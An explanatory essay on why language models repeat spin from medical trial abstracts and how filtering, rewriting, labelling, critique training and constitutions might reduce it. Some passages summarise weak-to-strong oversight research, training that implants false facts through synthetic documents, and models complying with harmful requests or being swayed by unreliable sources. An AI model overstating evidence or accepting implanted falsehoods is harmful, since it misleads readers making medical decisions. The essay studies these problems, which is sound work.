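Real text contains clues about its source that these equations lacked. Joshi, Rando and colleagues propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) that models can separate true claims from false ones because truthful writers share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can group these writers into a truthful "persona" and apply what it has learned about them to new topics.

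To test this, they trained a model called Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58% in the researchers' own ratings, and from 39% to 74% in an automated judge's ratings. Training on false answers cut the share to 10% or less. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so the improvement did not come from practice at answering questions.

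About 160 training questions worked as well as 650, which suggests that the model drew on something it had already learned. But Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On 83 questions from a different set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, an increase that could be due to chance.

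They also planted truthful and untruthful sources in a corpus of equations. Each equation began with the name of an invented agent, and each symbol had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. One agent was truthful about three symbols and never used the fourth. If other agents were truthful about all four, the model completed this agent's equations with true answers for the fourth symbol too. If the other agents were each truthful about only two, the model completed them with false answers, even though true answers for that symbol appeared elsewhere in the corpus.

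A trial report may resemble an agent who is truthful about only some symbols. Boutron and colleagues found more spin in abstract conclusions than in the results sections of the same articles, so precise numbers are not a reliable sign of a careful conclusion. Systematic reviewers and statisticians may be more consistent. If so, a small set of their conclusions could teach a model to write carefully about many kinds of trial. Both points are inferences from a small experiment that gave the model every agent's name, so it did not have to work out who was writing.

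### A preference for formal text

Some of the clues that models use to choose between conflicting claims could make spin harder to remove. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two contradictory sets of facts about each, such as different birthplaces and universities, with each set in a different style. They then trained LLaMA 2 7B on both sets. Both were equally common, so a model with no preference would favour each style about half the time.

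| Styles compared | How often the model favoured the facts in the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 64% |
| Scientific report and novel | 62% |
| Newspaper and social media | 61% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 60% |

The model still preferred the newspaper's facts when the researchers rewrote the short, plain test sentences in the style of a novel, so its preference did not come only from a match in style between the test and the training text. In another family of models, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

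Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour formal text because it more often agrees with the rest of the corpus. They tested this by attributing facts about people to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, other texts supported the first group's facts nine times as often as the second's. The model then favoured the first group's facts about different people, for whom there was no other evidence. The same method reversed the model's existing preference for newspapers over novels when the other texts mostly agreed with the novels.

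This is a problem when the training text includes spun abstracts, because they have the features that led the model to favour one version over another. Abstracts are formal and usually well spelled, and press releases and news stories often repeat their claims. A critic's social media post pointing out the spin lacks these features. Formality also doesn't help a model choose between a spun abstract and a careful one, because both look like scientific writing.

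This application is an inference, and the preference was modest. Li and colleagues added invented facts after pretraining, so their results may not apply to real corpora or to how authors interpret results. The reversal is more encouraging because it shows that a model can learn to favour a different kind of source if other text consistently supports that source.

### Students that surpass their teachers

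Researchers can also get planted errors from a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they studied a small model supervising a larger one. They trained the small model, called the teacher, on correct answers and used it to label new examples. They then trained the larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do:

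share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (model trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students usually did better than their teachers. On language tasks, a student from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Judging how a claim is worded is probably more like this last task than the others, which is a reason for caution about spin.

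A student can surpass its teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining, and the teacher's labels mainly show it which task to perform. But students also copied mistakes, agreeing with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, and Burns and colleagues found in early tests that students improved more when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

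They reduced the copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method might not work for spin, because rewarding confidence could strengthen any expectation of optimistic conclusions that the student learned in pretraining.

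Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. The student models may not have learned to represent a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make that behaviour easier to copy. Spin seems to be one such behaviour, since at least one of the models Yun and colleagues tested could identify it almost perfectly.

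### Which errors the student inherits

These experiments are from 2023, and later work has mostly tried to explain them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75% because the two models know different things. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Moniri and Hassani proved that in simple models a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher while keeping harder knowledge from its own pretraining. The student can also smooth out noise that the teacher has fitted too closely.

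A student is more likely to surpass its teacher if its predictions are close to the average of those made by the teachers that could have produced it, according to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). As in the voting theory, averaging would not remove a bias that all those teachers shared, so a student taught by typical readers of medical abstracts would probably still inherit their optimism.

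The gains from removing noise can be large. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that in some simplified networks the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error to a tenth would reduce the student's to about a hundredth. They also found conditions under which the student does not improve on its teacher.

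Errors that the student can represent are harder to remove. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows, for a type of linear model, that a student copies its teacher's error on the concepts it learns and mostly suppresses it elsewhere. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for another linear case. They divide the teacher's error into an inherited part, which the student can represent, and a filtered part, which it cannot:

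teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + the error it would have with perfect labels

Suppose the teacher's squared error is 5 and the student's would be 2 even with perfect labels. If the student inherits 1 of the 5, its error is 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it inherits 4, its error is 6, which is higher. Li and Cai give an example with these same two outcomes, which shows that a teacher's accuracy does not determine its student's. Large language models can represent spin easily, so a student would probably inherit most of it, although neither of these theories covers language models directly.

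Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a bias that is more like spin. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them because few of its training pictures show cows elsewhere. In their theory, a student with enough labels always improves on its teacher if unusual cases, such as cows away from grass, are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the examples the teacher labels for the student. If the proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may fail to improve even with unlimited data.

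Null trials could be the unusual cases in medicine. A teacher that has seen mostly successful trials may learn that a favourable conclusion means an effective treatment, and then mislabel a collection of mostly null trials. In experiments on pictures, Liu and colleagues improved the students by retraining them on the examples they were most confident about. But their theory assumes that the teacher learned from answers that were correct apart from random noise. Spun conclusions err in a consistent direction, so there is no guarantee that a student would improve if its teacher learned from them, even if null trials were as common in the teacher's training set as in the student's.

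A developer also cannot tell from the labels alone which errors a student will inherit. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, but the right answers differ, so the student does better than its teacher in one and worse in the other. A small number of correct answers can show which situation applies, but more unlabelled examples would not. For spin, people would have to produce those answers by comparing each conclusion with the trial's full results and registered plan, because other abstracts may contain the same error.

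## Filtering, rewriting and labelling the training data

A developer who can identify overclaims in a training corpus can delete the documents that contain them, rewrite the conclusions to fit the results, or keep the text and label it. No one appears to have published an experiment that tests any of these methods on spin. Researchers have tried all three on toxic language, harmful instructions or low-quality web pages, and some of the consequences for medical text follow from simple arithmetic.

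### What happens when a filter deletes spun abstracts

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 trial abstracts, 350 from null trials and 650 from successful ones. Of the null trials' abstracts, 60% contain spin, and for simplicity none of the successful trials' abstracts do. A detector catches 90% of the spun abstracts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, rates that are plausible given the better models' results in earlier tests. The developer deletes every flagged abstract.

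| Abstracts | Before | Deleted | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null trial, spun | 210 | 189 | 21 |
| Null trial, not spun | 140 | 14 | 126 |
| Successful trial | 650 | 65 | 585 |
| Total | 1,000 | 268 | 732 |

The filter deletes about 27% of the abstracts, and 3% of the remainder contain spin. Among null trials, the share with spin falls from 60% to 14%. Because this is well below half, a low temperature would now tend to reduce spin further instead of increasing it.

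However, filtering also shrinks null trials from 35% of the corpus to 20%. A model trained on the rest would describe a null result more carefully, but it would also learn that treatments succeed in 80% of trials instead of 65%. A better detector would make this slightly worse, and a perfect one would reduce null trials to 18%. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes more generally that filtering for quality also changes the mix of subjects in a corpus.

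The distortion is smaller if some abstracts of successful trials have spin too. If 20% of them did, the rate Singstock and colleagues found in myeloma, null trials would fall to 23% of the corpus. The developer could also include each remaining null abstract about 2.1 times, which would bring null trials back to 35% in the original example. But authors may find it easier to avoid spin when a treatment has clearly failed, so the remaining null abstracts may differ from the deleted ones.

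A more precise filter would delete the spun conclusion and keep the trial's results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared deleting individual tokens with deleting whole documents as ways to remove medical knowledge from small models without harming their knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, deleting tokens did less damage to biology. The largest model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

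Rathi and Radford either replaced the tokens they wanted to delete with a placeholder, or let the model read them without training it to predict them. A developer could use the second method on spun conclusions, so that the model reads them as context but isn't trained to imitate them. Null trials would still make up 35% of the corpus. But the method would miss the spin in other parts of the abstract. Rathi and Radford also wanted to remove their models' knowledge of a whole subject, which is different from teaching a model to word conclusions within a subject more carefully.

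### Reasons to keep flawed text

Large models may not need a filter for ordinary low-quality text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the best results if training went on long enough.

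The researchers project that, with around 10³⁰ computing operations, training on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would work best without filtering. That is about 2,000 times the computation used in the largest current training run they cite, so developers with less computing power still have reason to filter.

Mohri and colleagues mainly measured prediction loss on three collections of web, educational and synthetic text. They also used three common benchmarks of everyday reasoning and school science, which gave noisier results with roughly the same trends. None of these tests measures how careful a model's claims are, and a model can even lower its loss on human writing by predicting spin. The filters selected for traits such as English text, little repetition and general quality. They did not check for overclaiming, so most spun abstracts would pass.

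Mohri and colleagues also describe an exception that closely fits spin. They expect false text to do harm if it looks the same as good text, so a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. They think such text is rare on the web. In the four subjects they checked, documents supporting the right answer to a test question were more than ten times as common as documents contradicting it. But they were checking textbook facts. In reports of null trials, spun conclusions may outnumber careful ones, and both appear in the same journals in the same formal style.

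One of their experiments shows why the resemblance matters. When they added web pages with the words in random order to the training data, the larger models' predictions improved on average, perhaps because even a shuffled page shows which words occur together. But the benefit disappeared for the first word of a document, when nothing has yet shown whether the page is shuffled. A model may be in a similar position when it reaches the conclusion of a null trial, because the methods and results often give little sign of whether the authors will spin the conclusion.

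Their theory also implies that a filter brings a model closer to the right answer only if it keeps a larger share of the examples with that answer than of the examples without it. The filter in the table meets this condition for wording, because it keeps 90% of the abstracts without spin and 10% of those with it. It doesn't meet the condition when someone asks the model whether a treatment worked in a trial whose result was null. The filter keeps 42% of the abstracts from null trials and 90% of those from successful ones, so it makes the model's answer worse.

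Removing bad examples can also leave a model unprepared for them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests after further training on mathematics problems. The rate was 38.8% with unfiltered text and 43.8% with only the safest text. The researchers think the rate rose because the model had never seen unsafe material and so had not learned how to respond to it. A model trained only on careful abstracts might likewise have trouble when a user pasted in one that overstated its findings, although complying with a harmful request is a different failure from repeating an overclaim.

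### Rewriting conclusions to fit the results

A rewriter would compare the conclusion with the trial's primary outcome and confidence interval, and change only what they do not support. In the fulvestrant abstract, for example, it would replace "at least as effective" but keep the numbers.

If the rewriter corrected every spun conclusion that the detector caught, null trials would still make up 35% of the corpus, and only 6% of their conclusions (21 of 350) would contain spin. Deleting the caught trials instead would leave spin in 14% of the remaining null trials' conclusions, because deletion would remove most of the null trials along with their spin.

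The rewriter's own mistakes would be harder to deal with, because one model would write all the corrections, whereas human authors word their conclusions in many ways. If the model always concluded that the treatment "was not more effective", as the hand-edited version of the fulvestrant abstract does, 203 of the 350 null trials (58%), including the detector's false alarms, would have the same overstatement in the opposite direction. This new systematic error would be common enough for a low temperature to strengthen it.

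A rewriter trained to remove spin would also need to be trained to leave sound conclusions unchanged, or it would add needless doubt to them. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for a rewriter that makes unsafe passages safe. When the original passage was unsafe, the rewriter was rewarded if the new version was safe and well written. When the original was already safe, it was rewarded only for copying the text exactly. By the end of training, about 98% of the tokens in its versions of safe passages matched the original.

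Tan and colleagues also left the beginning of each document unchanged and rewrote only the next 128 tokens, so the model learned to continue an unsafe opening safely. For medical text, a developer could keep a paper's enthusiastic title and selective results and rewrite only the conclusion. This would train the model to write careful conclusions in contexts that usually lead to spin.

In this experiment, a model trained from scratch on the rewritten passages scored 96.7 for safety, compared with 85.2 for one trained on the originals. The overall quality of its writing hardly changed. When Maini and colleagues added versions of unsafe web pages rewritten to explain the risks, compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.8% to 33.6%.

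In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote ordinary web pages to improve their general quality. A large model worked out the purpose of each page and wrote a better version, and a classifier kept the best 10%. Mixing the rewritten pages with good original text raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points, with the largest gain in the largest model. About 82% of the added text came from pages that a quality filter would have thrown away. But models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those trained on good original text.

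These tasks do not measure whether the rewriting made claims stronger or weaker. Models often broaden claims when they summarise, so a developer who only asked a model to "improve" medical abstracts could add overclaims to the corpus. It would be safer to give the model the numbers and a specific rule about which claims they support, then check each new conclusion against the confidence interval.

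That check must not treat the original text as correct. Tan and colleagues also trained a model for factual accuracy, this time without a rewriter. A judge model compared several continuations of each document and rewarded the better ones, and the average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a large improvement. But they instructed the judge to assume that the human continuation was accurate, so if the document were a spun abstract, the judge could penalise the model for contradicting the spin. They also found that training for safety did not improve factuality and training for factuality did not improve safety, so a developer who wants careful claims probably has to reward them specifically.

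### Labels that the model can use

Labelling keeps every document but marks what kind of text it contains. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on small models with 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each one. The model learned to predict both kinds of text. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" marker.

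Labelling the training data reduced the average toxicity score of the model's writing to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary training. Filtering also worked well, and it was better than labelling at making models follow a style guide for computer code. But on two of the three tasks, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method. Labelling was more effective when it started early. On the third task, avoiding personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway.

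Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things a model should not imitate, but did not test for falsehoods. A scorer can usually detect an insult or a phone number from the sentence alone, but to label a conclusion as spun, it would have to compare the sentence with results elsewhere in the document, and sometimes with a registry.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) explains what a label changes. Without one, a model has to infer the kind of source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

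P(next word | text) = sum over sources of P(next word | text, source) × P(source | text)

Suppose that careful reviewers spin 10% of their conclusions about null trials and trial authors spin 70%. If the text so far is equally likely to come from either, the model will spin its conclusion 40% of the time. A few promotional phrases might raise the probability that the text comes from a trial author to 90%, and the rate of spin would rise to 64%. A label identifying the source as a careful reviewer would keep the rate at 10%, whatever the earlier text sounded like.

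The label's position affects what the model learns from it. In the example of 1,000 abstracts, the detector labels as careful the same 732 that pass the filter, and only 20% of those report null trials. If the label comes at the start of the abstract, the model will learn that careful abstracts usually report success, which would distort its answers about whether a treatment works. If the label comes between the results and the conclusion, the preceding text already shows whether the trial succeeded, so the label can affect only the conclusion's wording.

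The table compares the methods, assuming the same detector each time and a rewriter that makes no mistakes.

| What the developer does | Null trials in the corpus | Conclusions of null trials with spin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 60% |
| Deletes flagged abstracts | 20% | 14% |
| Deletes only flagged conclusions | 35% | 14% |
| Rewrites flagged conclusions | 35% | 6% |
| Labels conclusions and asks for a careful one | 35% | 14% |

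Labels have since worked in much larger models. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a judge model rate documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. They then trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch, putting a quality label from "low" to "high" in front of part of the training text. It averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training.

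In a related experiment, a model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one when the prompt had no label. A developer would therefore have to supply the "careful" label whenever people used the model, or train the model further to behave as if the label were there. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also found in controlled experiments that the benefit of such labels depends heavily on the information in the prompt.

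The criteria used to label text also matter. When Cui and colleagues used short written critiques in place of labels, the model did worse on one of two coding tests than a model trained in the ordinary way. They attribute this to a rubric designed for general writing quality, which did not cover things like whether code is correct. A well-written abstract with a spun conclusion would probably score well on the same rubric. A useful label for medical text would have to record whether the conclusion fits the primary outcome.

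Maini and colleagues instead labelled unsafe passages by inserting a special marker throughout them during pretraining. When the model later wrote text, they discarded the half of the possible continuations that were most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten text and other additions, this reduced compliance with harmful requests to about 8%, compared with about 30% when they introduced the marker only in post-training. Like Korbak and colleagues' result, this suggests that labels work better if the model learns them early.

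### Learning from text marked as false

Fact-checks, critical reviews and papers about spin repeat a claim to reject it. The rejection is a kind of label already in the text, but a model might learn the claim without learning the rejection.

The order of the text gives one reason to expect this. If the warning comes after the claim, the model predicts the claim without the warning in its context, so training on the claim is the same as if there were no warning. If the warning comes first, the model can learn that such claims are common after warnings without becoming more likely to make them elsewhere. Most critiques of a trial appear in a separate document, so the model usually trains on the spun abstract with no warning nearby.

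A clear warning in the prompt does not always keep an unreliable source from influencing a model. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models wrote summaries from a reliable source and an unreliable one, with instructions to ignore the unreliable one. The unreliable source still influenced every model's summaries to some extent. The study tested how models use text in the prompt, and training could have a different effect.

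*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) scores how strongly a model's internal activity marks a statement as false. The original model's average score for false facts was 0.534. After training on synthetic documents that asserted one of these facts, the model scored 0.006 for that fact but 0.324 for other false facts.

The researchers also trained models to accept false statements only inside a special tag. The scores were then close to zero inside the tag and 0.31 to 0.34 outside it, so a model can learn to treat the same statement differently depending on a marker. This is encouraging for labels, but the tag marked claims to accept, and a warning would have to stop the model from accepting them. A false fact is also simpler than a conclusion that goes a little beyond its evidence.

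### Letting the model's own signals choose the data

If a model's internal activity contains information about which statements are false, a developer could use that information to select training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The researchers split the texts into single claims and used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict which claims were true. They then trained the model on the claims predicted to be true.

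The table shows the percentage of correct claims when the models defined medical terms that were not in the training data.

| Training data | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Human-written reference text | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Model's own text, checked against the references | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| Model's own text, selected by the probe | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

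The models did best when trained on text that was less accurate than the human references. This is probably because training on correct but unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it has no basis for, an explanation that earlier studies also support. Part of the improvement over the untrained models came from saying less. On biographies, Mistral's answers fell from about 63 claims to 11, and its refusals rose from 1% to 29%. The researchers limited every training set to the same number of claims, so comparing the training sets with each other is more informative than comparing the trained models with the untrained ones.

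If the correction to a rewritten abstract's conclusion depends on a registry entry that the model cannot see, the model may learn to guess that authors have changed their primary outcome. Each training document should therefore include the evidence for any correction it contains.

It is less clear that a probe could find spin. The researchers scored claims against Wikipedia and trained the probe on labels from the same kind of source, so they had a separate standard of truth. If a model's training data includes an abstract, a press release and several news stories claiming that a drug works, its internal activity may mark the claim as true. The near-zero score after training on synthetic documents shows that repeated assertions can almost completely remove the signal. A probe trained on comparisons between conclusions and confidence intervals might do better, since some of Yun and colleagues'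 models could detect spin even when it influenced their ratings.

### Full articles and registry entries

A developer could also train the model on the full article about each trial instead of the abstract. Full articles include the numbers behind each conclusion and usually contain less spin than abstracts, but many of their conclusions would still need correcting.

A registry entry would add the primary outcome that the researchers chose before the trial, which the article may have changed. If the developer put the registry entry first, then the results and then the conclusion, the model could learn to predict the conclusion from the original plan. Where the researchers had changed the outcome, the developer would still need to rewrite or label the conclusion. Otherwise, the model would learn how researchers present such changes.

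Some registries also publish results for trials that never appeared in a journal. Adding these would give the corpus more null results, which would help offset what a filter removes. However, registry entries are mostly tables and short descriptions, and often have no conclusion. A model could learn from them what happened in a trial, but it would still need examples of how to word a null result carefully.

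## Training with critiques and written standards

A developer can train a model on an unaltered corpus of ordinary text, then on criticism of its own writing. This suits a model that can recognise spin but is still swayed by it, because the second stage only has to make the model use an ability it already has.

### How critique training works

In critique training, a model writes a draft and a critic looks for faults in it. The critic may be a separate model or the same one with different instructions. A model can then revise the draft, and the developer trains the original model to write the revised version on the first try. Alternatively, the critic picks the better of two drafts, and the developer rewards the model for writing like that one.

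William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tried an early version in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models on human examples of summarising passages, criticising the summaries and improving them. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people who did not. Because one model learned all the tasks, the researchers expected the critic to recognise any mistake that the writer could. By the same reasoning, the critic would also miss any mistake that the model could not recognise. The results also suggested that the models could detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques.

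In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic model to find errors in computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than people paid to review code. But it also invented bugs, which could lead a programmer to change code that already worked. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones. In medical writing, a critic would be inventing a fault if it objected that a well-supported conclusion goes too far.

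Small models can also learn to criticise well. A 7-billion-parameter critic in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (2024) scored 75.7% on a benchmark that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4 scored 78.8%, and other models of about the critic's size averaged 55.6%. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), 7-billion-parameter critics did better than a 70-billion-parameter model that had not been trained as a critic. The gains were largest in mathematics and code. On summaries, which are closer to the conclusion of an abstract, the paper's method had no clear advantage over another way of training critics.

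*Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic to tell good answers from bad ones and to give feedback that improves them. The trained critic doesn't need an answer key. A critic of medical writing would need both skills. If it always recommended more hedging, it would improve many conclusions about null trials, but it would also make sound conclusions worse because it couldn't tell which ones needed changing. None of these researchers tested their critics on spin.

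### When criticism helps

Critique training can only work if finding an overclaim is easier than avoiding one. If a model overstates a conclusion because it can't detect that the evidence is weak, the same model will miss the overstatement when it acts as the critic.

Finding overclaims may often be easier than avoiding them while writing. A writer has to choose what to mention, in what order and in which words, and the customary wording is the most probable. A critic can concentrate on whether the claims go beyond the results in front of it. In Yun and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet spotted spin almost perfectly but was still swayed by it, and many of the other models would have been poor critics.

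A critic's false alarms matter as much as the overclaims it misses. Suppose a model spins 58% of its conclusions about null trials. A critic catches 90% of the spun conclusions and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. A reviser then accepts every objection, which fixes the spun conclusions the critic caught but makes the sound ones it objected to too weak. After one round, 5.8% of the conclusions are still spun and 4.2% are too weak, so the share with a fault falls from 58% to 10%.

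Now suppose the model starts with only 5% of its conclusions spun. The same critic leaves 0.5% spun and makes 9.5% too weak, so the share with a fault doubles. Criticism reduces the number of faults only if

share spun at the start > false alarm rate / (catch rate + false alarm rate)

The threshold for this critic is 10%, so a developer needs a better critic as the model improves, or at least a reviser that can reject bad advice.

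Suppose a model spins 58% of its drafts and writes two for each trial, and a critic picks one of them. Both drafts will be spun 34% of the time, and exactly one will be spun 49% of the time. The critic's choice matters only in these mixed pairs. If it picks the careful draft in 90% of them, 39% of the chosen drafts will be spun. If spin biases the critic so that it picks the careful draft in only 40%, the share rises to 63%, which is above the original 58%, so training on the chosen drafts makes the model worse.

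A developer can also make overclaims easier to find by giving the critic more information than the writer had. For example, a critic needs the study's registry entry as well as the article to see that the researchers changed their primary outcome. As with a rewritten abstract, the training example would then have to include the entry too.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

A critic needs a standard to apply. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic supplied one in *Constitutional AI* (2022) by writing a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. They wanted to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. The method has two stages, the first based on revisions and the second on choices:

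1. A helpful model answers a prompt that invites a harmful response.
2. The same model criticises its answer, using a principle drawn at random from the constitution.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism, and may repeat the process with other principles.
4. The developers train a model on the final revisions.
5. This new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
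6. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then use it to reward the language model in reinforcement learning.

The critiques often made inaccurate or overstated complaints, but the revised answers were still usually less harmful. For the larger models, revising without a critique worked about as well. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities became so extreme that the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. An overstated complaint does little damage if the only goal is to avoid harm, because it just makes the answer more cautious. But needless caution is an error when the goal is to make careful claims, so the quality of the critique matters more.

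Anthropic began training its Claude models with this method in 2023 and has changed it considerably since. Claude now uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic has also replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, because it expects models to apply principles better in new situations if they understand their purpose. Its announcement includes no experiment comparing the list with the document.

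### One round on the breast cancer abstract

The same steps could train a model to word conclusions carefully. Suppose a model reads the methods and results of Osborne and colleagues' trial and drafts a conclusion. It has learned mostly from conclusions written by trial authors, so it writes that fulvestrant is "at least as effective" as anastrozole and that the end points slightly favour fulvestrant.

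The developer gives the critic the principle that an answer should claim no more and no less than the whole confidence interval for the primary outcome supports, and should identify secondary outcomes as secondary. The critic should object that the interval runs from 0.74 to 1.14, so the disease may progress up to 14% faster on fulvestrant. It should add that the trial set no noninferiority margin, and that the remark about end points relies on secondary outcomes.

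A good revision would state that the trial did not establish which drug delays progression longer, and give the range of effects that fit the data. It could add that responses lasted longer on fulvestrant, but that this was a secondary outcome. The developer then discards the draft and the critique, and trains the model to write the revision directly from the results.

In the second stage, the judge compares new conclusions, and its choices depend on how the developer worded the principle. The table shows what a judge would choose if it applied each principle literally.

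| Principle | "At least as effective" | "Was not more effective" | "Did not establish which drug delays progression longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts accurately | May pass, since the numbers are right | May pass | Passes |
| Do not overstate a treatment's benefits | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Claim only what the whole interval supports | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The first principle is too vague to change much and could backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, most made broad claims more often. The second principle would remove the spin but allow the opposite overstatement, which appears in the hand-edited version of this abstract. Only the third gives a reason to choose the best conclusion.

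The training set would also need successful trials. If a drug had a hazard ratio of 0.70 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.82, the critic should approve a plain statement that the drug delayed progression. Without examples of the critic approving strong claims, the model might learn to hedge every conclusion.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that cover honesty and uncertainty, though neither is specifically about medical research. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in many accounts of human ethics. For example, they say Claude should not pretend to love a disappointing gift, a white lie that many people think is fine.

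OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) advises the model to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should be more explicit about its uncertainty the less certain the answer is and the more harm a mistake could cause.

| Issue | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Convey neither more nor less than the model has | Express doubt when it matters to the user's decision |
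| Official scientific views | Stay calibrated to the evidence, even if official bodies disagree | Emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support |
| Selective emphasis | Never use it to create a false impression, even with true statements | Do not use it to pursue an agenda, or withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding |
| Excessive caution | Do not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy | Prefer a confident right answer to a hedged right answer |

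The constitution's rule against selective emphasis covers much of what researchers call spin, including the fulvestrant abstract's focus on secondary outcomes. A summary consisting only of "the authors conclude that fulvestrant is at least as effective" would be accurate but could still break the rule.

The difference over official views matters for the most demanding goal, a model more careful than the best available text, because such a model must sometimes disagree with a respected source. But allowing disagreement only helps if the model's judgement is better than the source's. A model that had learned the optimism of trial abstracts might dismiss a cautious official review because of it.

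OpenAI's version ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This improves on the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues criticised, which give a wrong answer the same score as "I don't know". But the ranking doesn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, so it doesn't determine how confident a model should be before answering. It also depends on whether an answer turns out to be right, not on whether the evidence supported it. The odds that fulvestrant delays progression at least as well as anastrozole were better than three to one, so a confident claim would probably count as right even though it overstated the evidence.

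Some of the Model Spec's examples deal more directly with careful claims. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "127" breaks the guideline because it is too precise, while "100-150" is acceptable. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another and neither company has explained, the model should not present a guess as fact. Replying only that the matter is speculation also breaks the guideline, because the model could have described the reported reasons.

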